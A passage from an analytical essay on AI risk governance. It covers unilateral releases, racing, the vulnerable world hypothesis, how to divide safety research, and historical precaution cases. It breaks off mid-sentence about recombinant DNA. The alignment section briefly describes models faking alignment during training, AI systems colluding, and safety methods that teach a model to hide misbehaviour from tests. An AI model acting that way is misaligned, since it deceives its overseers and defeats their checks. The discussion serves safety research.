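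The curse also applies when any one member of a group can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A treaty to halt AI development would have the same problem if it worked only when every capable country joined, because any one of them could block the halt by continuing. Giving more countries an independent say would then make a halt less likely, even if most of them wanted one.

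### Can well-meaning developers avoid it?

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They may still disagree, and sharing can be dangerous when the information itself is hazardous. For example, a company deciding whether to publish detailed instructions for a new cyberattack could not safely circulate them to get advice.

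Another remedy is for each person to allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic. Careful bidders do something similar at auctions, where the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize. In a version of the model where actions are worth zero on average, with two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. People can do this without talking to one another, but they need to know roughly how many others could act. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage such calculations.

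Under the third remedy, moral deference, people keep their own opinions but follow a group decision. With five people and *V* at −1, requiring a majority vote reduces the chance of a mistaken action from 58 to 3 per cent. If the action were worth +1, a majority would still approve it 97 per cent of the time. A national law can have a similar effect within one country, but different national laws may only move the problem to the international level, where the most permissive country decides.

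The result also depends on who votes. If only organisations able to build a dangerous system can vote, those that gave up the work because they thought it too dangerous are left out, and the remaining voters will tend to be more optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues consider whether to include everyone the decision would affect and whether to exclude anyone who refuses in advance to accept the result, but they leave both questions open.

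A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that history doesn't support so much conformity. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with the same access would probably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be more memorable than failed ones, and that people in the past may have deferred to authority so much that a bias towards acting alone did some good.

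Their reply allows for treating some unilateral acts differently from others. An employee who reports that a company skipped its safety tests is acting alone, but others can investigate the claim and reject it if it is false. Nobody can reverse the release of a model's parameters. A norm against acting alone is therefore much easier to defend for releases than for whistleblowing.

### Racing

Developers may also take risks that they know are bad for society. Mengesha explains that speed brings a company market share and a stronger position, while the benefits of greater safety go mostly to other people. A company that slows down pays the full cost of doing so and may lose customers to one that does not.

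In a hypothetical example, two developers compete for a market worth 100. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning it if both are careful or both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, its chance rises to 80 per cent. Each developer that cuts corners adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster.

A developer gains 30 on average by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, so it will cut them unless it would lose more than 300 in a disaster. If each would lose 200, both cut corners and expect to end up with 50 − 0.2 × 200 = 10 each, although they could have had 50 each if both had been careful.

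Making developers pay for more of the damage would stop this race once their own loss passed 300. But a developer who thought that cutting corners added only 2 percentage points of risk would keep cutting them unless its own loss passed 1,500. Liability can make selfish developers take account of harm to others, but it does much less to correct optimism about the risk, which is enough to cause the unilateralist's curse. Limits on what developers may do without outside approval can address both problems.

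Uncertainty makes it harder for competitors to agree on restraint. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which groups had to contribute enough to avoid a shared disaster. When players did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who preferred to cooperate. AI companies don't know how much safety work would be enough either. Mengesha also notes that Anthropic's proposals allow it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. This protects Anthropic from losing ground by being careful, but one careless company can then lead others to weaken their safeguards.

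### Can rivals check one another?

Supporters of having many developers can answer that rivals also reduce risk by finding each other's mistakes, as Naam proposes. Finding a fault is a best-shot problem, since one company that notices it can warn everyone else. Competitors have the skill and a commercial motive to look, although that motive might also lead them to exaggerate what they find.

Suppose each of the five developers has a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic release, and each of its four rivals has an independent 40 per cent chance of noticing the fault in time. The chance that at least one rival notices is then 1 − 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or 87 per cent. If a warning always stops the release, the total risk falls from 23 to about 3 per cent, which is lower than the 5 per cent risk from a single developer that nobody checks.

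In this example, five developers are safer than one only if the rivals catch at least about 80 per cent of the faults. If a quarter of the faults were invisible to all four rivals, the total risk would be about 8 per cent and the single developer would be safer. A single developer could also invite outside experts to examine its systems, so the fairest comparison is with a monopolist that has to accept checks.

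Rivals would need access to a model before its release to catch faults in time, but companies guard their unreleased models closely. Even if a rival found a serious fault, the developer could ignore the warning unless a rule required such findings to delay the release.

Reviewers can also miss the same problems because they rely on the same supplier. Meta and Google train their models separately and compete with each other, but in 2026 models from both companies committed breaches in tests that the same contractor ran. Someone who treated these as two independent failures would infer too much about the models and too little about the testing arrangements. The models may still have been partly at fault, but the shared contractor is a reason to look for a common cause.

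Such a connection can greatly increase the chance that safeguards fail together. If two companies' tests each fail 10 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 1 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that half of each company's failures come from a fault at a shared contractor that makes both tests fail. Both then fail about 5.3 per cent of the time, although each company's own failure rate is still 10 per cent. Correcting the fault would help both companies, but a regulator has to know about the connection to ask for the correction.

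Correlated mistakes can be less dangerous than independent ones when any developer can release a system alone, because independent decisions create more chances for a catastrophic error. If the five developers always made the same mistakes, the chance of at least one catastrophic release would be 5 per cent instead of 23. Independence does make vetoes more useful, because another reviewer may catch what the first one missed.

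### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A few companies can at least negotiate with each other. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would happen if almost anyone could cause a catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since people cannot un-invent a technology. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

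His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but physicists did not know this before they investigated. If bombs had been easy to make, a few people willing to destroy cities would have been enough to end civilisation as we know it.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless society changes in certain ways. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He calls the present world "semi-anarchic" because governments cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a crime, states cannot reliably solve their most serious shared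 problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Persuasion and mental health care could reduce the number of such people, but Bostrom expects this to help only a little. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed for devastation could lie anywhere in a range of several powers of ten. If that range spans three to six powers of ten, each equally likely, then halving the number of potential attackers, a change of about 0.3 powers of ten, reduces the risk by only 5 to 10 per cent.

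Bostrom therefore considers two much stronger measures. Extremely effective policing would let states stop individuals before they acted. In one scenario, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review the recordings. Strong global governance would stop states from using a dangerous technology against each other or from refusing to police it at home. He lists AI among the technologies that might one day give an advantage to whichever state struck first.

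Waiting until the danger is obvious may not work, because a surveillance system takes years to build and treaties can take decades, while a discovery could be misused within days. Bostrom suggests that governments might build the surveillance capacity in advance without using it fully, though he accepts that even an idle system would make oppression more likely.

He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the world isn't vulnerable. He also doesn't conclude that governments should build these powers, because he leaves aside most of the arguments against them. Surveillance could protect a dictatorship from rebellion, and a world government could become a single point of failure and prevent anyone from ever trying an alternative.

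A rough calculation shows why people who accept his reasoning can still disagree about the policy. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the world is vulnerable, and that central powers would then lower the chance of devastation from 90 to 30 per cent. Overall, they would reduce the risk of devastation by 12 percentage points. If they also created a 15 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, they would be worth having only if devastation were at least 1.25 times as bad as the tyranny.

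In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković questions the idea that inventions arrive at random, like balls drawn from an urn. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so he proposes mapping the possible paths of development and identifying the dangerous ones before anyone takes them. Governments could then restrict a few lines of research instead of monitoring everyone. A map would be less useful for AI abilities that nobody foresees, and a detailed public map could show attackers where to look.

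Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule can create the people Bostrom fears. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. A novel is weak evidence about how often this happens. On Bostrom's assumptions, doubling the number of potential attackers would raise the risk by only 5 to 10 per cent, so the objection is strongest if surveillance creates many enemies and fails to catch them.

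### How long do the deciders stay few?

Open-weight models make Bostrom's question more pressing for AI because they can extend a problem from a few developers to a very large number of users. Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, have measured a delay of months between the best closed models and comparable open-weight ones. Bostrom imagines that a dangerous new biotechnology might stay in expert hands for several years, during which laboratories could screen their staff and governments could prepare. A delay of months leaves much less time for such precautions.

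The number of users matters even if nearly all are careful. If a hundred groups obtained a model that could cause a catastrophe, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing one with it, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did. For an ordinary capability, such as better translation, giving a hundred groups access would bring mostly benefits. Naam adds that many current cyberattacks come from people who bypass the safeguards of closed commercial models, so keeping a model closed doesn't keep out every attacker.

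The average lag is also an imperfect guide to any one danger. An open-weight model could match a closed one on general tests but still be worse at planning cyberattacks, or it could catch up at planning cyberattacks first. And the lag indicates when somebody could release a comparable model, not whether they will choose to. Under present arrangements, any developer that catches up can make that choice for everyone, so an agreement among the leading companies to withhold a dangerous ability would last only until a capable outsider released a model that had it.

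## Should safety research be spread across methods and timelines?

More developers increase the risk of a catastrophic release, but more attempts to find a safety technique mostly help, because everyone can use one that works. Funders still have to decide how many methods to support, and how to divide money and people between work that would matter most if advanced AI arrives soon and work that needs decades.

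### Why parallel attempts pay

The economist Richard Nelson studied a similar choice for the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he found that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody is sure which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through an example that Nelson published in 1961. A prototype of a fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each design has a 40 per cent chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish a good one, if there is one. The table shows the average results, with each month of delay counted as $1 million in the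 last column.

| Strategy | Cost ($ million) | Months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

The second prototype is worth its cost because it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40 to 64 per cent. A third is worth building only because it saves time. Scherer added the last row to cover trying designs one after another, which Nelson had not considered. This strategy is the cheapest and the slowest.

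The case for parallel safety research depends partly on timelines. If transformative AI were forty years away, researchers could try one method, learn from its failure and move on to the next, but if it were three years away, they might not get a second attempt. Scherer adds that trying methods in sequence looks better when lessons from each project help the next, while parallel work looks better when simultaneous projects can share ideas or when a second success has value of its own. A second success is valuable in AI safety because developers can often use several safeguards together.

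The atomic bomb project shows how hard it can be to tell early on which method will work. In 1942, American officials were supporting five ways of producing the material for a bomb, and expected each to cost about $100 million. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941 but proved unworkable at the time, and officials cancelled the planned production plant within a year. Two other methods, used together, produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb. If officials had funded only centrifuges, they would have had to start again in the middle of the war.

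### When methods share an assumption

Suppose five safety methods each have a 20 per cent chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67 per cent.

Now suppose that all five work only if people can reliably judge a model's answers, and that there is a 50 per cent chance that they can. If they can, each method has a 40 per cent chance of working. Each still has a 20 per cent chance overall, so someone who assessed them one at a time would notice no difference. But the chance that at least one works is now

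0.5 × (1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>) = 0.46

Adding more methods that rely on the same assumption could never raise the chance of success above 50 per cent. A sixth would add about 1.6 percentage points, while a method that didn't need the assumption would add more, even with only a 3 per cent chance of working. A funder who always supported the most promising remaining project would therefore choose badly here.

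### Which alignment methods fail together?

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked how far existing methods of alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) share weaknesses. They were examining defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one can hold if another fails. This gives much less protection when the safeguards tend to fail together.

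They compared seven methods:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds more common.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI system rates the answers according to written principles.
- In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
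- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- In representation engineering, researchers find and alter patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty.
- "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger one on the combined result.

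The table shows which methods Dung and Mai consider vulnerable under each of seven conditions. It marks two entries for iterated amplification as unclear because their summary table and text conflict.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept costly safety measures | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
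| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging a task is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
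| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and easy to combine, but they share nearly all the same weaknesses. A company that used all three might think it had three layers of protection when it had little more than one. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only the last condition in the table clearly makes both fail. However, Dung and Mai know of no leading general-purpose model with debate built in, and nobody knows whether it would work in one.

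The comparison rests on argument rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It doesn't consider how likely each condition is. Scientist AI has only one definite weakness, but that may be enough to stop anyone from using it, because companies would probably choose more capable systems. Dung and Mai suggest public funding for such methods, since a public project would have less reason to fear falling behind competitors. The comparison also leaves out safeguards that work after training, such as monitoring, which may fail for different reasons from all seven methods.

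Dung and Mai conclude that if most of the methods in use share their weaknesses, developers should be more cautious with systems that could cause a catastrophe. Shared weaknesses are therefore a reason both to diversify research and to restrain the most dangerous systems until researchers find methods that fail for different reasons.

The case for parallel attempts also assumes that people can tell which one has succeeded, and deception would make this harder. The Air Force could test-fly its prototypes, but a safety method might only teach a model to hide its bad behaviour. In the example of five independent methods, suppose that tests pass every method that works but also one in ten of those that don't. If developers choose at random among the methods that pass, their chance of ending up with a working method falls from 67 to 58 per cent, and they have a 23 per cent chance of adopting one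 that doesn't work and believing they are safe. Work on better tests can therefore be as valuable as work on another method.

### How many people does each method need?

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, gives a mathematical account of how a scientific community should divide its efforts. In his example, chemists trying to work out the structure of an important molecule can either study X-ray photographs or build physical models. Every chemist thinks X-rays are more promising and uses them, so if only model-building can solve the problem, nobody solves it.

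In Kitcher's simpler version, *n* researchers using a method succeed with probability

*p*(1 − e<sup>−*kn*</sup>)

where *p* is the chance of success with unlimited effort and *k* is how quickly the method responds to extra people. For simplicity, he assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. Suppose *p* is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building, and *k* is 0.1 for both. If all 20 chemists use X-rays, they have a 43 per cent chance of success. If 13 use X-rays and seven build models, they have a 51 per cent chance. With only five chemists, however, all five should use X-rays.

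Kitcher thought ambition could help produce a useful split. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and all the chemists using the successful method are equally likely to win it. Some will then move to the less crowded method. With these numbers, they settle at 16 and four, which gives them a 50 per cent chance of success, almost as good as the best split.

The rewards in AI may have the opposite effect. Dung and Mai point out that training on human feedback also makes models more helpful and less likely to insult customers, so companies would pay for it even if they cared nothing about catastrophes. Researchers who want their work used therefore have a good reason to choose methods like this, but these methods share most of their weaknesses with one another. Funders could offset this by paying for methods with little commercial value.

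Spreading researchers too thinly can waste their effort. In Kitcher's other version, a method makes little progress until it has a critical mass of people. A team with a fraction *x* of the people it needs has 3*x*<sup>2</sup> − 2*x*<sup>3</sup> of the method's full chance of success. Suppose each of the five independent safety methods needs 20 researchers to reach its full 20 per cent chance, but the whole field has only 20 people. With four people on each method, each has about a 2 per cent chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is 10 per cent. If all 20 worked on one method, the chance would be 20 per cent. Reaching 67 per cent would take a hundred researchers, with 20 on each method.

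Needing a critical mass of researchers also makes a new method hard to start, since the first person to switch achieves very little alone. Kitcher's solution is for whole laboratories to switch together. For AI safety, this suggests funding teams to work on neglected methods instead of giving small grants to isolated researchers.

Diversity can protect a field from agreeing too early, but it also has to end at some point. In 1954, a study of samples from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers stopped looking for a bacterial cause of stomach ulcers. The study had used a stain that showed the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Once the evidence was clear, though, continuing to treat ulcers as a disease of excess acid would have harmed patients. According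 to *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, the mechanisms that keep alternatives alive can also delay agreement on a theory that works. In AI safety, such a delay would leave people using systems with known faults.

Not all models of scientific communities favour dividing researchers among different approaches. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found errors in an influential earlier model and concluded that it had not shown a benefit from dividing the work. They also found that looking for novel approaches is not always the best way to search. A funder therefore needs some reason besides neglect to think that a method might succeed where the popular ones fail.

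### Should funders back more than one kind of AI?

Funders can also support several kinds of AI, as Gans suggests, in case the leading kind turns out to be harmful. Nuclear power shows the risk of neglecting the alternatives. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, and private companies then developed the same design for power stations. Heavy-water reactors had lower running costs at first and were probably safer, but by the time people worried about safety, the other designs were far behind.

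In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) nevertheless finds that spreading scientists across technologies isn't always the best protection. In his model, two technologies compete and, as in his work on adoption, people discover harm only through use. Suppose each improvement to a technology adds a benefit of 10, and a harmful technology causes 15 in harm however much it improves. After one improvement, the harm exceeds the benefit, so society should abandon the technology. After two, its benefit is 20, so society should keep using it. Putting more scientists on the leading technology can therefore also be insurance, because it may improve enough to be worth having even if it proves harmful.

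This argument depends on harm being limited and not growing as the technology improves. If the possible harm were 1,000 instead of 15, a second improvement would make no difference, and the only useful insurance would be a safer alternative. Acemoglu and Lensman instead assumed that a more capable technology does more damage. Gans's result could apply to an AI tutor that teaches well while making some students lazy, but it doesn't support continuing with a kind of AI that might escape human control.

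### Short and long timelines

Safety researchers also have to choose which timeline to prepare for. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, perhaps only quick work on today's models will help. If it arrives in 2050, new kinds of AI, new institutions and a larger workforce could all exist by then.

One argument for concentrating on short timelines is that if advanced AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each person's contribution matters more. Another is that researchers can postpone much of the work needed for a late arrival, but not the work needed for an early one. Researchers in the 2040s will also know more about the systems they have to make safe.

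A simple model turns these arguments into a division of effort. Suppose each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value, which economists call logarithmic returns. There is a 30 per cent chance of short timelines, in which research is twice as useful as it would be on long ones. If a share *s* of effort goes to short timelines, the total value is

0.3 × 2 × ln *s* + 0.7 × ln(1 − *s*)

At the best share, moving a little effort either way gains nothing, so 0.6/*s* = 0.7/(1 − *s*) and *s* = 0.6/1.3, or 46 per cent. In general, each future's share is proportional to its probability multiplied by the usefulness of working on it.

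The rule applies to the whole field, not to each person. If only 20 researchers out of 100 were preparing for short timelines, the next researcher would do about 3.4 times as much good by joining them as by joining the other 80, so someone who thinks short timelines are unlikely might still be right to prepare for them.

The main objection is that some valuable work cannot produce results in time. A five-year research programme is worthless if AI arrives in two years, and a new university course takes most of a decade to produce experienced researchers. If these limits made research half as useful on short timelines instead of twice as useful, the best share would fall from 46 to 18 per cent. The answer therefore depends on the project, since testing a current model for deception might be twice as useful on short timelines, while developing a new mathematical theory of safe AI might be useless.

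People who disagree about dates would also divide effort differently. With usefulness still doubled, someone who puts the chance of short timelines at 10 per cent would give them 18 per cent of effort, and someone who puts it at 60 per cent would give them 75 per cent. Both would keep some effort in each future, because under logarithmic returns the first few researchers are always very valuable. If research needed a critical mass, as in Kitcher's second version, a small field might do better to prepare for only one future.

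A funder can use the same rule to divide effort according to how hard alignment will be. Suppose the funder gives a 50 per cent chance that it is easy, 30 per cent that it is moderately hard and 20 per cent that it is extremely hard. Extra research may add little in the easy case, where present methods would have worked without it, and it may fail in the extremely hard case. If its usefulness is 0.5, 3 and 1 in the three cases, about two-thirds of effort should go to methods for the moderately hard case, even though the easy case is the most likely. The extremely hard case would still get about 15 per cent, which could go to research to show governments why they needed to stop.

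A shared forecast can be a weakness, just as a shared technical assumption can. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories belong to the same social networks and have similar incentives, so their errors may be correlated. A forecast that AI will arrive early also attracts investment, which may speed up development. If every safety project assumed that AI would arrive by 2028, an error in that date could leave them all poorly designed, however varied their methods.

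### How much preparation is enough?

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. Sarma and colleagues set out the case for preparing for transformative AI to arrive early, which is that being unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. If it arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments that prepared early will have spent money on testing, expertise and monitoring sooner than necessary, but all three will still be useful.

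There is also a case against giving early dates too much weight. Money spent on speculative dangers cannot go towards present problems or beneficial uses of AI. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from new competitors and restrict tools that defenders need. They can also discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. These harms are easier to overlook than a disaster because they appear slowly and are spread across many people.

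Sarma and colleagues warn that the asymmetry, taken to extremes, could justify "almost any level of precautionary spending", since a supporter can defend each new project by pointing to a possible catastrophe. One remedy is to ask how much risk each extra sum removes. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, and each $10 billion spent on safety halves the remaining risk. The first $10 billion prevents an expected loss of $50 billion, the second $25 billion and the third $12.5 billion. The fourth would prevent only $6.25 billion, less than it costs, so the government should stop at $30 billion. If the catastrophe were ten times as costly, the government should stop at $60 billion. A worse catastrophe justifies more spending, but not unlimited spending, as long as the loss is finite and each further sum removes less risk.

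Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful whenever AI arrives from those that depend on its timing. Governments can hire technical experts, build the capacity to test AI systems and set up forums for international cooperation without knowing when AI will arrive. Strict safety requirements in the near future make sense only if timelines are short, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense only if they are longer. Sarma and colleagues want officials who adopt policies that depend on timing to state their assumptions openly and review them as evidence arrives. For example, officials should reconsider plans that assume a late arrival if AI systems automate more than half of AI research. But the paper advises against automatic responses to such thresholds, because the right threshold is hard to choose in advance and people often disagree about what crossing it means.

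The right time to act also varies with the kind of policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend putting security measures in place before a model's release, based on what it can do in tests, and assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, because someone could steal it. Support for research and training should stay steady, since stopping and restarting with each new forecast would waste years of work. Help for workers can wait for signs of lost jobs or falling wages, but governments must prepare to provide it beforehand. Expanding unemployment insurance and retraining can take years of legislation and administration, and AI might replace many workers before governments finish.

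Even policies that would be useful on any timeline may come too late on the shortest ones. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI by 2029 or sooner, and Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready by then. They advise starting immediately and prioritizing what governments can do quickly. For example, an agency could arrange access to a company's unreleased models within months, but training new specialists to examine them would take much longer.

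## What do earlier technologies show about caution, permission and parallel attempts?

In the debate about AI, supporters of caution often cite the history of asbestos, while opponents of central control cite that of encryption. Such cases show what has happened at least once, but they are a poor guide to how often caution helps, because people usually choose them for how they ended.

### Warnings that governments ignored

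In 1898, Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust contained sharp, glass-like particles and injured people who breathed it. When the British government decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). *The Precautionary Principle*, a page by the campaign group International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, quotes a Dutch estimate from the same report that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have meant some 34,000 fewer victims and saved the Netherlands 41 billion guilders.

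Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, develops slowly, which made it easy to delay action. The European Environment Agency expected British cases to peak 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports did. A government that waited to judge the danger by the number of deaths would already have exposed another generation of workers.

Asbestos is one of 14 hazards in the report, which also covers radiation and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Its editors asked each chapter's author when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did about it, what their actions cost or saved, and what others could learn. Many of the authors had taken part in the events they described, including Joe Farman, who discovered the ozone hole and wrote about the ozone layer. They knew their subjects well, but some had spent years arguing for stricter rules.

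All 14 hazards in the report proved real, so it cannot show how often early warnings are right. If 100 equally credible warnings had appeared in 1898 and 10 had been correct, a study of those 10 would find that earlier action would have saved lives in every case. But a government that acted on all 100 would also have restricted 90 harmless things.

Some precautions are worth taking even at those odds because they do little harm if they turn out to be unnecessary. In 1854, the physician John Snow suspected that a London water pump was spreading cholera and recommended removing its handle, although most experts thought the disease spread through the air. If he had been wrong, people would have had to fetch their water elsewhere until someone put the handle back.

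### How many alarms were false?

The European Environment Agency also looked for needless precautions and invited industry representatives to suggest some, but found no suitable examples. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), written for the agency's second volume, reports a more thorough search. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few works by critics of regulation.

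Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity and scientists later had high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
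| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms concerned swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but the evidence for this is weaker than "four out of 88" suggests. They judged only 32 cases to be either real risks or false alarms, so one in eight of those was a false alarm. If half of the unresolved cases turned out to be needless regulation, the share would rise to 20 out of 64, or 31 per cent.

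Hansen and Tickner's standard also makes false alarms hard to find, because scientists can seldom be confident that something is harmless. Genetically modified organisms are one of the unresolved cases. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for labelling risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He wrote that it sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or ambiguous statistical associations as proof of a cause. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by their main finding.

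The swine flu case shows how a precaution can itself do harm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population against a pandemic that never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, led officials to suspend the programme. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases of the syndrome, including six deaths, and it was more common among vaccinated people than unvaccinated people.

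One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. This would have kept the choice open but delayed the start of vaccination. Other officials rejected the idea because in 1957 flu had spread before most people could be vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong given what people knew at the time, but they criticise officials for giving too little attention to dissent.

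Officials found a better compromise over nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat but can form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978, the US Department of Agriculture required producers to use less nitrite, rather than banning it, and to add vitamin C or a similar compound so that less of the harmful chemicals would form. Average nitrite residues later fell to a fifth of their former level, and the meat remained as well protected against botulism.

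### What closing Japan's reactors cost

After the accident at the Fukushima nuclear power station in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors, which had supplied about 30 per cent of its electricity. Power companies burned more fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. It found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather.

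An earlier version of the paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities that held 28 per cent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country was affected equally, the total would be about 4,600. The Cato Institute's research brief of the same title compares a nationwide estimate of this kind with the accident's death toll, an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The 2019 abstract claimed that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident, but the abstract of the published version omits that claim.

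The comparison is also the wrong one for judging the shutdown, because closing the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. Officials needed to weigh deaths from the shutdown against those another accident might cause. On these estimates, the shutdown caused about 1,140 deaths a year. If another accident would have killed 1,362 people, as this one did, the shutdown would have saved lives only if the yearly chance of an accident was above 84 per cent. For an accident a hundred times as deadly, the threshold would have been 0.84 per cent. The case against the shutdown is therefore strong unless a much worse accident was possible.

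Most of the deaths attributed to the accident came from the evacuation, which was also a precaution. Some evacuation was probably necessary, but blaming all these deaths on the accident understates the harm done by caution.

In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) disagree with Neidell and colleagues about the cause of the extra deaths. He and Tanaka found that higher prices explained only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use. The government had also asked people to save electricity, with summer targets of up to 15 per cent in some regions, and advised households to use fans where possible or set their air conditioners to 28°C. He and Tanaka compared regions with different targets and estimated that the campaigns led to about 7,710 premature deaths a year, mainly because people used less air conditioning on very hot days. Neidell and colleagues had found no effect of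 prices on deaths in the heat.

The two estimates measure different things, so we should not add them. Both assume that trends in deaths in regions that relied heavily on nuclear power would otherwise have been similar to those in the rest of the country. But both suggest that caution about one danger cost lives through another. The case for erring towards caution assumes that people can remove a hazard without creating significant new risks, as a discussion of risk assessment from the US National Academies notes, but that assumption was false in Japan.

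Better planning might have prevented many of these deaths. The energy-saving measures were voluntary, and the government could have told older people to keep their air conditioners on, or paid for their heating. The studies therefore measure only the harm from this shutdown as Japan carried it out.

### A pause that scientists observed

Recombinant DNA techniques let biologists join genes from different organisms and copy them in bacteria. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. No accident had happened, but the scientists feared altered bacteria might escape, since the species they mostly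 used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut.

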